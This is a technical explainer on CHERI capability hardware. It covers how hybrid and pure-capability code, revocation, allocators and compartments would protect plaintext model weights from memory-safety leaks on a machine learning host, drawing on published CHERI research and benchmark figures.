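# Hybrid and pure-capability CHERI: what partial adoption would protect on a machine learning host

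## What are CHERI's hybrid and pure-capability modes?

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a processor extension that SRI International and the University of Cambridge have been developing for about fifteen years. An ordinary pointer is only a memory address. On a CHERI machine, a pointer can instead be a capability, which carries its own bounds and permissions. The processor checks these on every use, and software cannot forge a capability. CHERI might help protect a machine learning host, the server whose CPU, operating system and software feed one or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips that run a model's arithmetic and have their own memory). The host's operator can encrypt a model's weights on disk and on the network, but the machine has to decrypt them to compute with them. Anyone who can read the memory that holds the decrypted weights can copy the model.

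Kernels, device drivers and the fast libraries underneath Python are written largely in C and C++, which don't check that a pointer stays inside its object. RISC-V International (2024) attributes most software vulnerabilities to this weak protection in its draft CHERI standard for RISC-V, an open processor instruction set. Heartbleed, a well-known bug disclosed in the OpenSSL encryption library in 2014, leaked data through such an error. A client sent a short message with a false, much larger length, and the server copied back that many bytes, so the reply included whatever was next to the message in memory, sometimes private keys. The same mistake in a process that holds plaintext model weights could leak parts of them. This is an inference, as is most of what can be said about CHERI on a GPU server, because nobody appears to have published a test of such a system.

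CHERI would stop the Heartbleed copy at the end of the buffer, but only if someone had recompiled the copying code to use capabilities. A CHERI processor can also run old programs unmodified, so an operator could convert only part of a host. The weights' protection would then depend on which code uses capabilities and on what the processor checks for the rest.

### What a capability contains

On a 64-bit processor, a capability takes up 128 bits of ordinary memory, twice the size of a plain pointer, plus one hidden bit. Davis (2026) calls it a 129-bit capability in *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI*. The first 64 bits hold the address, as in a plain pointer, and the other 64 hold the bounds, permissions and a type field.

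An early version of CHERI stored the two bounds in full, at 64 bits each, in 256-bit capabilities. Current versions compress them. As Watson, Moore and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to CHERI* (2019), a pointer usually lies inside its object or close to it, so the leading bits of the address and both bounds are mostly the same and the capability can store them once. It stores the remaining bits in a format like floating point, with an exponent and a mantissa. Small objects get bounds exact to the byte, but the bounds of large objects can fall only at coarser intervals, so the memory allocator has to align and pad those objects to keep their bounds from overlapping. Weight tensors can run to gigabytes, so their bounds would be among the coarser ones. If the allocator aligns and pads them correctly, they should take up a little extra memory without exposing a neighbouring object.

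A capability's permissions determine whether it can be used to read, write or execute memory and, separately, whether it can be used to load or store other capabilities. A program can therefore give a library a buffer that the library can read but not write, or one that it can fill with data but not with working pointers.

The hidden bit is the tag, which marks whether the stored value is a valid capability. It has no address of its own, and ordinary stores cannot set it. The hardware keeps one tag for every aligned 16 bytes of memory and moves it together with the data. If a program overwrites any byte of a stored capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag, and the bits can still be read as a number but no longer work as a pointer. An address that an attacker sends over the network does not work as a pointer either, because it arrives without a tag. Tags add one bit for every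 128, or about 0.8% of memory. *CHERI with a Linux on top* (Edge, 2025) reports a consistent figure of under 1%, given by Carl Shaw of the processor design firm Codasip at a Linux security conference.

### The rules for making and using capabilities

Under CHERI's provenance rule, software can make a new capability only from an existing valid one. Under the monotonicity rule, the new capability's bounds and permissions cannot exceed those of its parent. When the machine starts, the hardware gives the firmware root capabilities that cover all of memory. The firmware derives narrower ones for the boot loader, and this continues through the hypervisor and the operating system to the application, where the memory allocator derives a capability for each object.

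The *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* (Watson, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports machine-checked proofs that these properties hold for CHERI-MIPS, the version on which the research began. The proofs cover the definition of the instruction set, but not any particular chip or the software that chooses the bounds.

A single load shows the rules at work. Suppose a capability covers 1,000 bytes, with a base of 5,000 and a top of 6,000, where the top is the first address outside the object. A program asks for *n* bytes at address *a*. In the CHERI-MIPS definition the processor goes through these steps:

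1. It checks that the tag is set.
2. It checks that the capability is not sealed (see below).
3. It checks for permission to load.
4. It checks the bounds: *a* + *n* ≤ 6,000 and *a* ≥ 5,000.
5. It checks alignment, and only then translates the address and reads memory.

An eight-byte load at 5,992 passes because it ends exactly at the upper bound of 6,000, but an eight-byte load at 6,000 causes a hardware exception and returns no data. A real core runs the checks in parallel with the address calculation, so they need not add five steps to every load.

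Software can also seal a capability, and no code can then alter it or use it to access memory until an authorised operation unseals it. A sealed entry point, or "sentry", is a sealed code pointer that other code can jump to but cannot redirect to a different instruction. Jumping to the sentry unseals it.

### The PCC and the DDC

Programs compiled for ordinary processors contain no capabilities, yet a CHERI processor permits no memory access without one. Two special registers fill the gap.

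The program-counter capability (PCC) replaces the plain program counter, the register that holds the address of the current instruction. Before executing each instruction, the processor checks that the PCC has its tag, that it permits execution, and that its bounds contain every byte of the instruction. This applies to both old and new programs.

When a program loads or stores data through a plain integer pointer, the processor checks the address against the bounds and permissions of the default data capability (DDC). Some versions of the architecture first add an offset taken from the DDC to the integer. The check applies even to programs compiled before CHERI existed.

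The protection that check provides depends on how much memory the DDC covers. If the DDC spans the program's code, global variables, heap and stack, an integer pointer that strays from one object into any other will still pass the check. A narrower DDC confines the program to a smaller region. Pure-capability programs normally run with the DDC set to NULL, a capability that grants no access, so any attempt to use an integer as a pointer causes an exception.

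Each load or store instruction takes either a capability or an integer as its address, and the processor never uses the tag to decide which. If it did, an attacker could corrupt a capability, clearing its tag, and the processor would treat the result as an integer address under a permissive DDC. On RISC-V, the two kinds of load share instruction encodings to save space, and the processor's current mode determines which kind it executes.

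CHERI does not check every memory access. According to the CHERI Alliance's *X730* (2026), the certification record for Codasip's X730 processor, capabilities do not bound page-table walks, which are the memory reads the processor makes to translate addresses. Debug mode turns off every CHERI check, and the record leaves protection of the external debug port to the rest of the chip.

### Three meanings of "hybrid"

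People writing about CHERI use "hybrid" for a kind of processor, a kind of code and a kind of installation, which causes a good deal of confusion.

Applied to the architecture, "hybrid" means that CHERI keeps ordinary virtual memory and adds capabilities to it. A capability normally holds a virtual address, which the memory management unit still translates through page tables. An operating system can still separate processes with virtual memory and use capabilities for finer protection inside each one. Whoever controls the page tables therefore still controls which physical memory a capability refers to. Every CHERI processor with virtual memory is hybrid in this sense, even if all its software uses only capabilities.

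In hybrid code, the programmer marks certain pointers as capabilities and the compiler leaves the rest as integers under the DDC. Its designers meant it for boot loaders, early kernel start-up and the layers that pass data between old and new programs. In the current revision of the programming guide, Watson and colleagues write that hybrid code gives "little or no memory protection" and advise against its general use. Shaw also recommended against mixing the two kinds of pointer in one program.

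The third use refers to a whole machine that runs pure-capability, hybrid and old programs side by side. "Mixed deployment" is a clearer name for this. *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions* (Watson, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) describes something close to it when it says that CHERI's hybrid approach allows gradual adoption. Developers can port the critical components to use capabilities throughout, and enclose others, largely unmodified, so that they interact with the rest only in controlled ways. Advice against hybrid code does not rule out a mixed deployment, because a machine can run pure-capability and old programs together without any hybrid applications.

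CheriBSD, the CHERI research version of the FreeBSD operating system, is a working example of a mixed deployment. It runs all three kinds of program at once, and its kernel comes in hybrid and pure-capability builds. To support this mix, the developers added more than 100 functions between the system calls and their implementations, by Davis's count, for tasks such as constructing the capability the kernel needs when an old program passes it an integer pointer.

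The reason to mix the two modes is that porting software to pure-capability mode can take a lot of work. The KDE desktop needed changes to only 0.02% of its code, but the Chromium web browser, at over 40 million lines, took about 18 person-months to reach basic functionality. A machine learning host runs a large amount of software from many suppliers, so a mixed deployment seems the likelier first step there too, though no one has reported trying it.

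### Legacy, hybrid and pure-capability code compared

Legacy code is code compiled for ordinary integer pointers. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) likens running it on a CHERI system to running 32-bit programs on a 64-bit processor. In pure-capability code, every pointer is a capability, including those the programmer never sees, such as return addresses and the pointers the compiler and linker create to reach global variables.

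| Kind of code | Pointer size on a 64-bit machine | Binary compatibility | What the processor checks on a data access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 64 bits | Existing programs run as they are, if the operating system supports them | The DDC only |
| Hybrid | 64 bits; 128 bits plus tag for marked pointers | Mostly compatible with legacy code | Marked pointers: their own bounds and permissions. All others: the DDC |
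| Pure-capability | 128 bits plus tag | Incompatible with legacy code; needs recompiling, with its libraries | The pointer's own bounds and permissions; the DDC is normally NULL |

The incompatibility comes mainly from pointer size. Data structures that contain pointers have a different layout in pure-capability code, so a legacy library and a pure-capability program cannot pass them to each other directly.

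A CHERI chip may not support the top two rows of the table. In RISC-V International's draft standard, the base instruction set is the pure-capability one, and support for integer pointers is an optional extension named Zyhybrid. A chip without that extension could be fully CHERI-compliant but unable to run existing RISC-V binaries. The X730 has an earlier draft of the same feature.

### Memory safety, revocation and compartments

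Spatial safety means that a pointer cannot reach outside the object it belongs to. Pure-capability code gets it from bounds that software sets and the hardware enforces. The heap allocator sets them for heap objects, the compiler for stack objects, the linker for global variables, and the kernel for larger memory mappings. If an allocator returns a capability to its whole pool of memory, the processor enforces only those overly wide bounds.

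Temporal safety means that a program cannot use a pointer to an object after freeing that object. On CHERI, software provides this through revocation, a sweep that invalidates old capabilities to freed memory before the memory is reused. When a program frees an object, the allocator puts its memory in quarantine. Once enough has built up, the system searches registers and memory for capabilities that point into the quarantined regions and invalidates them. CHERI's tags make the search reliable because they distinguish a pointer from a number that happens to look like one. The X730 speeds up revocation with extra page-table bits, which record the pages where capabilities have been stored and block the loading of capabilities from pages that the sweep has not yet reached.

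On processors of this class, the guarantee is slightly weaker than the name suggests. A stale pointer may keep working while its memory is in quarantine, but it cannot reach that memory once the allocator has given it to a new object. This could matter a little for weights, because until the next sweep a stale pointer might still read weights that a program has freed without erasing. It could not read weights that a program later loads into the reused memory.

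Both guarantees concern individual objects. A compartment is a larger unit, a part of a program that can reach only the memory for which it holds capabilities. Developers have long split programs such as web browsers into separate processes for the same purpose, but processes share memory only in whole pages, and switching between many of them is slow. CHERI compartments can share one address space and exchange a single buffer by passing one capability. A program moves between compartments through an exception or by jumping to a matching pair of sealed capabilities, so it can enter a compartment only at a point that the compartment defines. Compartments limit the damage from still unknown kinds of bug, which bounds checks are not designed to do. Shaw described compartments as the more interesting half of CHERI.

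These protections depend on a trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for them to hold. For a pure-capability program, it includes at least the processor, the tag storage, the kernel, the compiler, the linker and the allocator. The hardware can have bugs too. Codasip's engineers found and fixed several vulnerabilities during their own testing, including a bounds check done in the wrong order during speculative execution, in which a processor does work ahead of time based on a guess.

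### The hardware that exists

Arm's Morello is the CHERI machine closest to a server. Arm released it in 2022 as a limited run of prototype boards for companies and universities to evaluate. The boards have a quad-core 2.5 GHz processor adapted from the Neoverse N1, a core that Arm designed for servers. The CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge runs its own website on one, with CheriBSD and a pure-capability build of the NGINX web server split into compartments. Morello's speed is a poor guide to what a commercial CHERI server chip would achieve, because Arm designed the chip in about a year and included several competing mechanisms so that researchers could compare them.

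Codasip's X730 is a 64-bit RISC-V core that chipmakers can license. It has a memory management unit, and it executes instructions in order, which makes it much simpler than the N1. Codasip can build it with or without CHERI, which allows a fairly clean comparison. In Shaw's figures, CHERI adds less than 5% to the silicon area and leaves the maximum clock speed unchanged, and CHERI code runs less than 5% slower overall. These are the vendor's numbers, and Edge's account of the talk does not say which programs Codasip measured. The figures do not apply directly to a large server core, or to software that stores many pointers and so needs noticeably more memory when each one doubles in size.

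The first ICENI chips came back from the factory in March 2026. They are microcontrollers from SCI Semiconductor that run at up to 250 MHz. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), written by a co-founder of the company, describes them as the first silicon of CHERIoT, the CHERI variant for small embedded devices. In the same month, the non-profit lowRISC opened the source of a 64-bit design that can run Linux. lowRISC offers the design for simulators and one reprogrammable test board, and invites partners to turn it into a chip, according to its *CHERI-Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open* (2026). Codasip has sold its low-end processor line to Onsemi and now works only on CHERI processors, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Onsemi picks up Codasip’s low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million* (2026).

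The draft RISC-V standard still classes its hypervisor support as experimental, which would be a gap for any server that runs virtual machines. As of April 2026, the hardware listed in the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Products* consisted of two licensable cores, three development boards and the ICENI chip. Only Morello derives from a server core, and none of the listed products is an accelerator.

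## What does pure-capability code stop that hybrid code lets through?

A server process on a machine learning host might hold a 64 KiB request buffer and an 80 GB mapping of plaintext weights. If the server has a bug like Heartbleed, a client can send a short request with a stated length of 1 MiB, and the server will copy 1 MiB into its reply, starting at the beginning of the buffer.

In the worst case the weights start directly after the buffer, and the reply contains the buffer plus 960 KiB of weights. In a real process, other data or unmapped pages would often lie in between, so the over-read might never reach the weights. But a faulty offset could skip over that gap. If the client could choose the offset, it could copy the whole model in about 76,000 replies of 1 MiB.

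### One load in four programs

Suppose the server copies eight bytes at a time. The first 8,192 loads stay inside the buffer. The 8,193rd would read the eight bytes just past the buffer's end, which hold the model's first four weights if each weight is 16 bits.

In legacy code, and for any unmarked pointer in hybrid code, the DDC is the only capability that limits this load. *CheriABI* (Davis, Watson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the DDC covers the whole user address space in ordinary hybrid programs. The weights are on readable pages in that space, so the load succeeds.

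In pure-capability code, the load goes through a capability whose upper bound is the end of the buffer, so the processor raises an exception and returns no data. CheriBSD turns the exception into a signal that terminates the process by default, so the client can crash the server but gets no weights.

| Program | Limit on the 8,193rd load | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | The DDC, covering the whole user address space | 960 KiB of weights in the reply |
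| Hybrid, with the buffer pointer marked and narrowed to 64 KiB | The end of the buffer | Exception |
| Hybrid, with the same pointer cast to an integer for an old library | The DDC | 960 KiB of weights in the reply |
| Pure-capability | The end of the buffer | Exception |

In the second row, the programmer must narrow the pointer's bounds as well as mark it. Richardson (2020), in *Complete spatial safety for C and C++ using CHERI capabilities*, explains that hybrid code converts an integer pointer to a capability relative to the DDC. The new capability therefore starts with the DDC's bounds, and the programmer has to reduce them to 64 KiB. The copying routine must also accept a capability. Even then, a bug in any unmarked pointer elsewhere in the process could reach the weights.

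### What a cast does to the bounds

A library that hasn't been recompiled takes integer pointers, so a hybrid program must convert its capability to an integer pointer before calling it. The conversion keeps the address and drops the bounds, permissions and tag. The caller still has the original capability, but the library's loads go through the DDC. If the library returns the address and the program converts it back, the new capability has the DDC's bounds, so the 64 KiB limit no longer applies.

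The CHERI compiler used to make these conversions silently. Richardson added a warning and two explicit forms of cast for programmers who want the conversion. The warning helps programmers find where the bounds are lost, but an old library still receives pointers without those bounds, so its memory accesses are not checked against them.

If a pure-capability program stores a pointer in an ordinary integer variable and later casts it back, the result has the right address but no tag, and the first attempt to use it causes an exception that crashes the program. In hybrid code, the same cast gives access to the whole address space. Programmers who need to hold a pointer as an integer in pure-capability code can use the standard C type `uintptr_t`, which the compiler implements as a capability.

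The over-read could also happen in the kernel, if a server makes a system call to send 1 MiB starting at the buffer instead of copying the data itself. On CheriBSD, the kernel reads a pure-capability program's memory through the capability that the program passed, so the read fails at the end of the buffer. A legacy program passes only an integer address, which the kernel turns into a capability based on that program's DDC, so the kernel reads past the buffer and sends the weights.

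### The CheriABI process model

CheriBSD runs pure-capability programs in an environment called CheriABI. When the kernel starts such a program, it sets the DDC to NULL and gives the program separate capabilities for its code, data, stack and arguments. The linker, compiler-generated code and the allocator then derive bounded capabilities for individual objects. The system call `mmap`, a common way to load a large file of weights, returns a capability bounded to the new mapping.

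Davis and colleagues tested CheriABI on 291 small C programs, each with three faulty versions. One version overran its buffer by the minimum possible, typically one byte, and the others by 8 and 4,096 bytes. Conventional MIPS builds caught 4 of the minimum overruns, 8 of the 8-byte overruns and 175 of the 4,096-byte overruns, while CheriABI caught 279, 289 and 291. The 12 minimum overruns that CheriABI missed stayed within a single object, for example running from one field of a structure into the next. The comparison was with legacy code, but hybrid code checks unmarked pointers against the default data capability (DDC) in the same way, so it should do about as badly with those pointers.

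They also traced the capabilities that an OpenSSL server created while it started up, connected to a client and exchanged a small file. About 90% gave access to less than 1 KiB, and none to more than 16 MiB. In a legacy build, every pointer could have reached any mapped memory in the process. A model server would need at least a few much wider capabilities, because some of its code has to read the weights, but the pointer to the request buffer would not be one of them.

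This protection added fairly little overhead on the test processor, a simple in-order design running at 100 MHz. Setting up a PostgreSQL database took 6.8% longer under CheriABI than in the conventional build.

### The pointers that hybrid code leaves bare

A compiled program contains many pointers that its programmer never wrote. Richardson gives the example of a C function that passes a global variable to a function in another file and returns the result. The source contains no pointers, but the compiled code needs one to find the variable, one to call the other function, and one to return to its caller.

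Programs often keep the addresses of global variables and functions in a global offset table, a list that the linker fills in. The return address usually goes on the stack, next to local variables. C++ programs also have tables of pointers to the functions that each class uses. In a hybrid program, all of these and the stack pointer are plain integers, even if every pointer in the source is marked as a capability.

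Attackers want these pointers because the pointers determine what the program does next. In return-oriented programming, an attacker overwrites return addresses on the stack so that the processor jumps through a series of short instruction sequences already in the program. If an attacker did this to the hybrid server in the example, using an overflow through an unmarked pointer, the bounds on the request buffer would not stop the attack. The attacker could have the process read the weights with ordinary loads, which the DDC permits, and send them out with the program's own networking code.

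In pure-capability code, the return address is a capability. Overwriting it with ordinary data clears its tag, so returning causes an exception. An attacker would have to replace it with another valid code capability.

How much that would achieve depends partly on how the program links to its libraries. Richardson built one scheme in which the PCC covers a whole library, which runs nearly as fast as the conventional scheme, and another in which the PCC covers only a single function. If code pointers cover a whole library, an attacker who obtains one may be able to jump anywhere in that library. The sentries described earlier prevent this.

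### What hybrid code is good for

The bare pointers and the wide DDC largely explain why Watson and colleagues advise against general use of hybrid code. They have mainly used it to connect pure-capability programs to older code.

The 2019 CheriBSD kernel was hybrid code. Most of its internal pointers were integers, but it used pointers marked as capabilities for nearly all its access to the memory of user programs.

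In the developers' first, simpler design, code at the system-call boundary checked each capability's bounds and permissions, then passed a plain address to the existing kernel functions. This took only a few months of part-time work. But some arguments, such as file paths, arrive without a stated length, so the boundary code could not tell how much memory the kernel would read. If it measured the path first, another thread could change the path before the kernel used it. The developers initially skipped the checks for such arguments, and later rewrote the kernel to carry capabilities all the way to the point of use.

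A wrapper around an old tensor library would probably have the same weakness. It could check a buffer's size before the call, but nothing would then stop the library from accessing memory outside the buffer.

### Bounds that are too wide

Pure-capability code can also fail the over-read test if its allocator sets bounds that are too wide. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* (Bramley, Jacob and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a simple allocator that reserves 64 GiB and hands it out piece by piece. It compiles unchanged as pure-capability code, and `malloc` appears to work, but every pointer it returns has bounds covering the full 64 GiB. A server that took both its request buffer and its weights from such a pool would leak the weights, as the legacy program does.

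Many large programs contain their own allocators, which request a big block of memory and divide it up. When porting software to CHERI, Richardson had to find these allocators by hand, knew of no compiler tool that could find them, and thought some might have been missed. Any machine learning framework that manages its own memory pools would presumably need the same search.

Structures also lead to wide bounds because, by default, a pointer to one field can reach the whole structure. This explains the 12 overruns that CheriABI missed. A compiler option narrows these pointers, but it can break common C code that uses a pointer to a field to find the structure containing it. Thread-local variables had a similar problem in 2019, when one set of bounds covered all of a library's thread-local data. CheriBSD 26.07 introduced a new default interface to strengthen memory safety for these variables.

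The compressed format also rounds the bounds of very large objects. By the guide's formula for 64-bit CHERI-RISC-V, the 64 KiB buffer must start and end at multiples of 128 bytes, and the 80 GB mapping at multiples of 128 MiB. CheriABI's `mmap` rounds the length up, which would add about 128 MB (0.16%) here, and fills the extra space with unreadable guard pages, so no neighbouring data is exposed. Dividing that mapping into separately bounded tensors would be harder, because the bounds of a 1 GiB tensor must fall at multiples of 2 MiB. If the file packs its tensors tightly, a pointer to one would probably reach slightly into the next.

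### Attacks on the allocator

Bramley and colleagues also attacked seven allocators or allocator builds running as pure-capability code on Morello. They assumed the attacker had already taken over part of the program and was trying to get more access than its capabilities allowed.

| What the attacker does | Allocators that allow it |
|---|---|
| Shrinks a block to one byte, enlarges it again and reads the old contents | dlmalloc, jemalloc, libmalloc-simple |
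| Gives up permission to write to a block, then regains it by asking for a resize | dlmalloc, jemalloc, the simple allocator after adaptation for CHERI |
| Submits a pointer without a tag and gets back a valid one | None |
| Frees a shrunken block, requests one of the original size and reads the old contents | jemalloc, libmalloc-simple |
| Obtains two blocks whose bounds overlap | The simple allocator before adaptation |

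Five of the seven allocators failed at least one of the five attack tests, including CheriBSD's default, jemalloc, which failed three. Only the newer of two snmalloc builds passed all five. The older build passed four and hit what the researchers believe was an internal bug during the overlap test.

These results matter more when a program is split into compartments, one of which may be hostile, than when the attacker is a remote client who can only trigger an over-read. Some of the fixes are simple. An allocator can erase the unused part of a block when shrinking it, and can ensure that a resized block has no more permissions than the pointer the caller passed in.

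The same researchers found that their benchmarks took about 1.6 times as long in pure-capability mode as in hybrid mode, with either jemalloc or snmalloc. They thought much of the difference probably came from immature compilers and Morello's prototype hardware.

### Reading what an earlier object left behind

Suppose the example server frees a 64 KiB block that held part of the weights, and `malloc` later reuses the block for a reply. If the server writes 1 KiB into the block but sends all 64 KiB, it also sends 63 KiB of weights. Even a pure-capability program allows this leak, because the pointer is valid and every load stays within its bounds.

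The usual defence is to fill memory with zeros before reuse. *Mon CHÉRI* (Gülmez, Englund and colleagues, 2024) says that security analyses of CHERI generally assume that compilers and allocators do this. It cites a Microsoft assessment of vulnerabilities reported in 2019, which found that CHERI's default protection could have mitigated 31%, and partial temporal safety another 24%. Protection against reading uninitialised memory could have mitigated at least 12%.

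Their own proposal adds a third bound to each capability that marks how far the program has written into the object. A new object starts unreadable. Each store that continues from the previous one moves the bound up, and the processor allows loads only below it.

In tests, the prototype caught the errors in all 560 faulty programs taken from a standard US government test suite, and raised six false alarms on the corrected versions. Valgrind, a widely used debugging tool, caught 400 of the errors. On a small benchmark, the new check slowed the code by about 3.5% compared with ordinary pure-capability code, or 7% compared with code that uses no capabilities. It also needed 2% more processor logic.

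The prototype has to fit the extra bound into unused address bits, which limits its precision for larger objects. The 64 KiB buffer in the example is probably too large for it to track exactly.

### What revocation now covers

Bounds don't show whether an object still exists, so CHERI also needs the revocation sweeps described earlier. User programs on CheriBSD have had this protection for heap memory by default since release 23.11, according to CheriBSD (2023).

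*MMU based revocation* (Kurd, 2026) explains that the allocator marks quarantined memory in a bitmap provided by the kernel, then requests a sweep, which the kernel runs separately for each process. The sweep also searches kernel memory for old pointers, according to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026).

If a custom allocator reuses blocks without taking part in revocation, those blocks don't get this protection. The heap guarantee also doesn't cover a pointer to a local variable whose function has returned, and an operator can turn revocation off for a particular process. The programming guide lists heap temporal safety for CheriBSD's user programs but not for its kernel, and lists only pointer integrity and spatial safety for CHERI Linux. The lack of temporal safety on Linux would be a serious gap for a machine learning host, since most GPU servers run Linux.

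Weights mapped from a file may need separate treatment because they do not come from `malloc`. *Address space reservations*, a set of slides from the BSD developers' conference BSDCan, describes a program that unmaps a file but keeps a pointer to it. If `malloc` then maps new memory at the same address, the old pointer reaches the new data. The same could happen in a server that unloads one model and loads another. The slides propose revocation for this case too.

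Several proposals try to stop stale pointers from working in the period before the sweep. *CHERI-D* (2026) gives each object a protected identifier for its lifetime, and its prototype stopped the use-after-free and double-free errors in all 2,422 test programs. *PoisonCap* (2026) marks freed memory so that the processor immediately refuses access to it. It also zeros the memory before reuse, which would fix the leftover-weights leak. Its reported overhead is no higher than that of existing revocation combined with zeroing.

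### Errors that break no memory rule

CHERI does not check whether a program ought to be using a valid pointer. The code that copies weights to an accelerator must hold a capability to them. If that capability covers the whole mapping, a wrong index could reach any part of the 80 GB without going out of bounds. A download function that forgets to check who is asking could send the entire weights file, and CHERI would allow every memory access involved.

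## Can capabilities confine a program that was never recompiled?

The legacy server in the earlier example leaked weights because its DDC covered the whole user address space. Trusted code can set a much narrower DDC before starting an old program. If it also narrows the PCC, the processor confines the program to a small part of memory, even if the source code is unavailable. *The Arm Morello Evaluation Platform* (Grisenthwaite, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) describes this as one use of the DDC.

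It is also the best argument for a mixed deployment. An operator could convert the software that handles weights and keep many old libraries as they are, provided those libraries never need the weights.

### Entering an old program and getting control back

Suppose a model server holds 80 GB of plaintext weights and also accepts images, which it decodes with an old JPEG library that exists only as a binary. Sartakov, Vilanova and colleagues (2022), in *CAP-VMs*, describe a way to call confined code on CHERI-RISC-V. Applied to the JPEG decoder, it would work roughly like this:

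1. The server reserves one contiguous region, say 256 MiB, for the decoder's code, global variables, heap and stack, and copies the JPEG file into it.
2. It derives a data capability that covers only this region, and a sealed code capability for the decoder's entry point.
3. It stores three sealed capabilities where the decoder can read them: the server's own DDC, the point in the server to return to, and a point for requesting services such as system calls.
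4. It loads the narrow data capability into the DDC and executes `CInvoke`, an instruction that accepts only a matching pair of sealed capabilities. The processor unseals the pair and puts the code capability in the PCC, and the decoder starts to run.
5. The decoder runs its ordinary instructions, and any access outside its region causes an exception.
6. To return, a short wrapper executes `CInvoke` on the sealed return point and the server's sealed DDC. The PCC switches to the server's code, which then puts its own DDC back.

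In the last step, the server's DDC becomes usable only once the processor is executing the server's code, at an address the server chose. An attacker who takes over the decoder can read the sealed capabilities and jump through them, but cannot load data with them. The attacker can also run capability instructions, but the provenance and monotonicity rules limit the resulting capabilities to memory the decoder could already reach.

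Old code cannot use a capability to one of the server's buffers because it contains no capability instructions. The server must copy data into the region or include some shared memory within the DDC's bounds. In CAP-VMs, the old program reads or writes a device file as if it were an ordinary file, and a small driver that can use capabilities copies the data.

A binary that expects to run at a fixed address also needs its addresses shifted. Morello's DDC can do this by adding its base to every address the program uses, so several copies of the same code can run in different regions. Grisenthwaite and colleagues call this controversial because it adds a third number to an address calculation that often limits a processor's speed. A commercial chip might leave this feature out. Recent descriptions such as Moore (2025), in *About CHERI*, still include the DDC, but a RISC-V chip without the optional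 Zyhybrid extension could not run the old decoder.

A narrow DDC limits only the program's own loads and stores. If the decoder could make system calls freely, it might open the weights file. CAP-VMs therefore has the kernel ignore any system call made directly by confined code, so every request must go through the sealed service point.

### The first compartments

*CHERI* (2015), by Watson, Woodruff and colleagues, introduced CHERI compartments. The kernel keeps a "trusted stack" for each thread. When one compartment calls another, the kernel saves the caller's return point there, clears every register that does not hold an argument, and enters the other compartment. Clearing the registers accounted for much of the overhead, but a capability left in a register would give the other compartment unintended access.

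On a 100 MHz prototype, an ordinary function call with no data to copy took about 12 cycles, and the same call into a compartment took 632. Sending the request to a separate process took about 41,000 cycles through a pipe and about 33,000 through shared memory.

The researchers also split tcpdump, a tool that parses network packets and whose parsers have had many bugs, into compartments. They examined 29 vulnerabilities reported between 1999 and 2015 and judged that their version mitigated all but two. The change added just over 1% to the code. When a parser fails, the exception goes to a handler outside the compartment, which can reset the parser and move on to the next packet. A timer handles parsers that never return.

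However, the code inside these compartments was pure-capability code. Legacy code in a compartment appears in the paper only as a design option. The cycle counts are still informative, because they measure the crossing, but the tcpdump result would be weaker for legacy parsers. In the prototype, most buffer overflows immediately caused an exception. In a legacy parser, an overflow that stayed inside the compartment would go unnoticed, and the attacker could take over the parser and falsify its output.

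### CAP-VMs against containers and processes

CAP-VMs confines code that uses ordinary pointers. Each compartment holds a program, its C library and a "library OS", a version of the Linux kernel's services that runs as part of the program. Many compartments share one address space, and the Intravisor, a trusted monitor of about 5,200 lines of C, sets their bounds. Sartakov and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls one compartment, including its library OS, but they trust the host kernel and hardware.

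The main performance test used the NGINX web server and the Redis database, which exchange a lot of data. CAP-VMs had 20–40% lower median latency than Docker containers on the same machine, and substantially higher throughput. Most of the gain came from copying each value twice, compared with four times in Docker's network path. To get this result, the researchers changed both programs to use CAP-VMs' faster communication calls.

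That comparison ran on a RISC-V board without CHERI, because the researchers could not yet get a Morello board. They replaced each capability instruction with an ordinary equivalent, so the programs did similar work but nothing enforced the isolation. They also ran Redis on a 100 MHz CHERI prototype, where the hardware enforced the isolation. On the prototype, 90% of requests took 14–19 ms, compared with 19–35 ms for separate processes communicating over TCP.

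In another test, closer to a machine learning host, the Python runtime and a compiled encryption library ran in separate compartments. With 32 KB buffers, encryption was 7% slower than without isolation, and decryption was 12% slower. With 16-byte buffers, the overhead was about 100%. Python code on a GPU server also spends much of its time calling compiled libraries, so the slowdown there would probably depend on how much work each call does.

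### Costs on Morello

Kressel, Lefeuvre and Olivier (2023), in *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities*, measured compartments of this type on a real Morello chip. A crossing usually took under 400 cycles, or 160 ns at 2.5 GHz, but took 900–1,000 cycles when the code and data were no longer in the cache.

The overhead depended heavily on how often the program crossed compartment boundaries. Isolating two text-conversion functions from the libsodium encryption library added 0.14% overhead to a benchmark. Isolating an encryption function that kept calling back out of its compartment added 12%. Isolating the file system code under the SQLite database, with about 2.5 crossings per thousand instructions, added 120%. Even so, this version was 1.4 times as fast as SQLite on the same board under ordinary Linux, where each file operation has to enter the kernel.

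The researchers tried two ways of sharing data. The first passes a capability for each shared object, which keeps the bounds tight but requires rewriting the receiving function, and this took an hour or two for each small function. The second places a shared region between two compartments and extends both DDCs to cover it. This suits old code better, and adapting SQLite took about two days, but both compartments can access everything in the shared region at all times. It also works for only two compartments, because a DDC covers a single contiguous range and a region has only two neighbours.

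*Enabling Security on the Edge* (Ferraro, Bastoni and colleagues, 2025) used a modified Intravisor to confine three pieces of network software on Morello: the TCP/IP library F-Stack, the bandwidth-measuring tool iperf3, and DPDK, which drives a network card without going through the kernel. When all three shared a compartment, each write took about 125 ns longer than without CHERI. Part of this may come from the measurement, because confined code had to leave its compartment to read the clock. When iperf3 had its own compartment, the extra time was about 200 ns.

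Bandwidth did not fall in either arrangement, reaching 941 Mbit/s on one port with and without compartments. When two applications competed for the network compartment, a write took about 19,000 ns longer because it had to wait for a lock. When the researchers deliberately made the programs read outside their bounds, the processor stopped them.

A gigabit link is slow for a GPU server. A 1,500-byte packet occupies it for 12,000 ns, so 200 ns per crossing hardly matters. On a 400 Gbit/s link the same packet takes 30 ns, so the software would have to send many packets per crossing to keep up.

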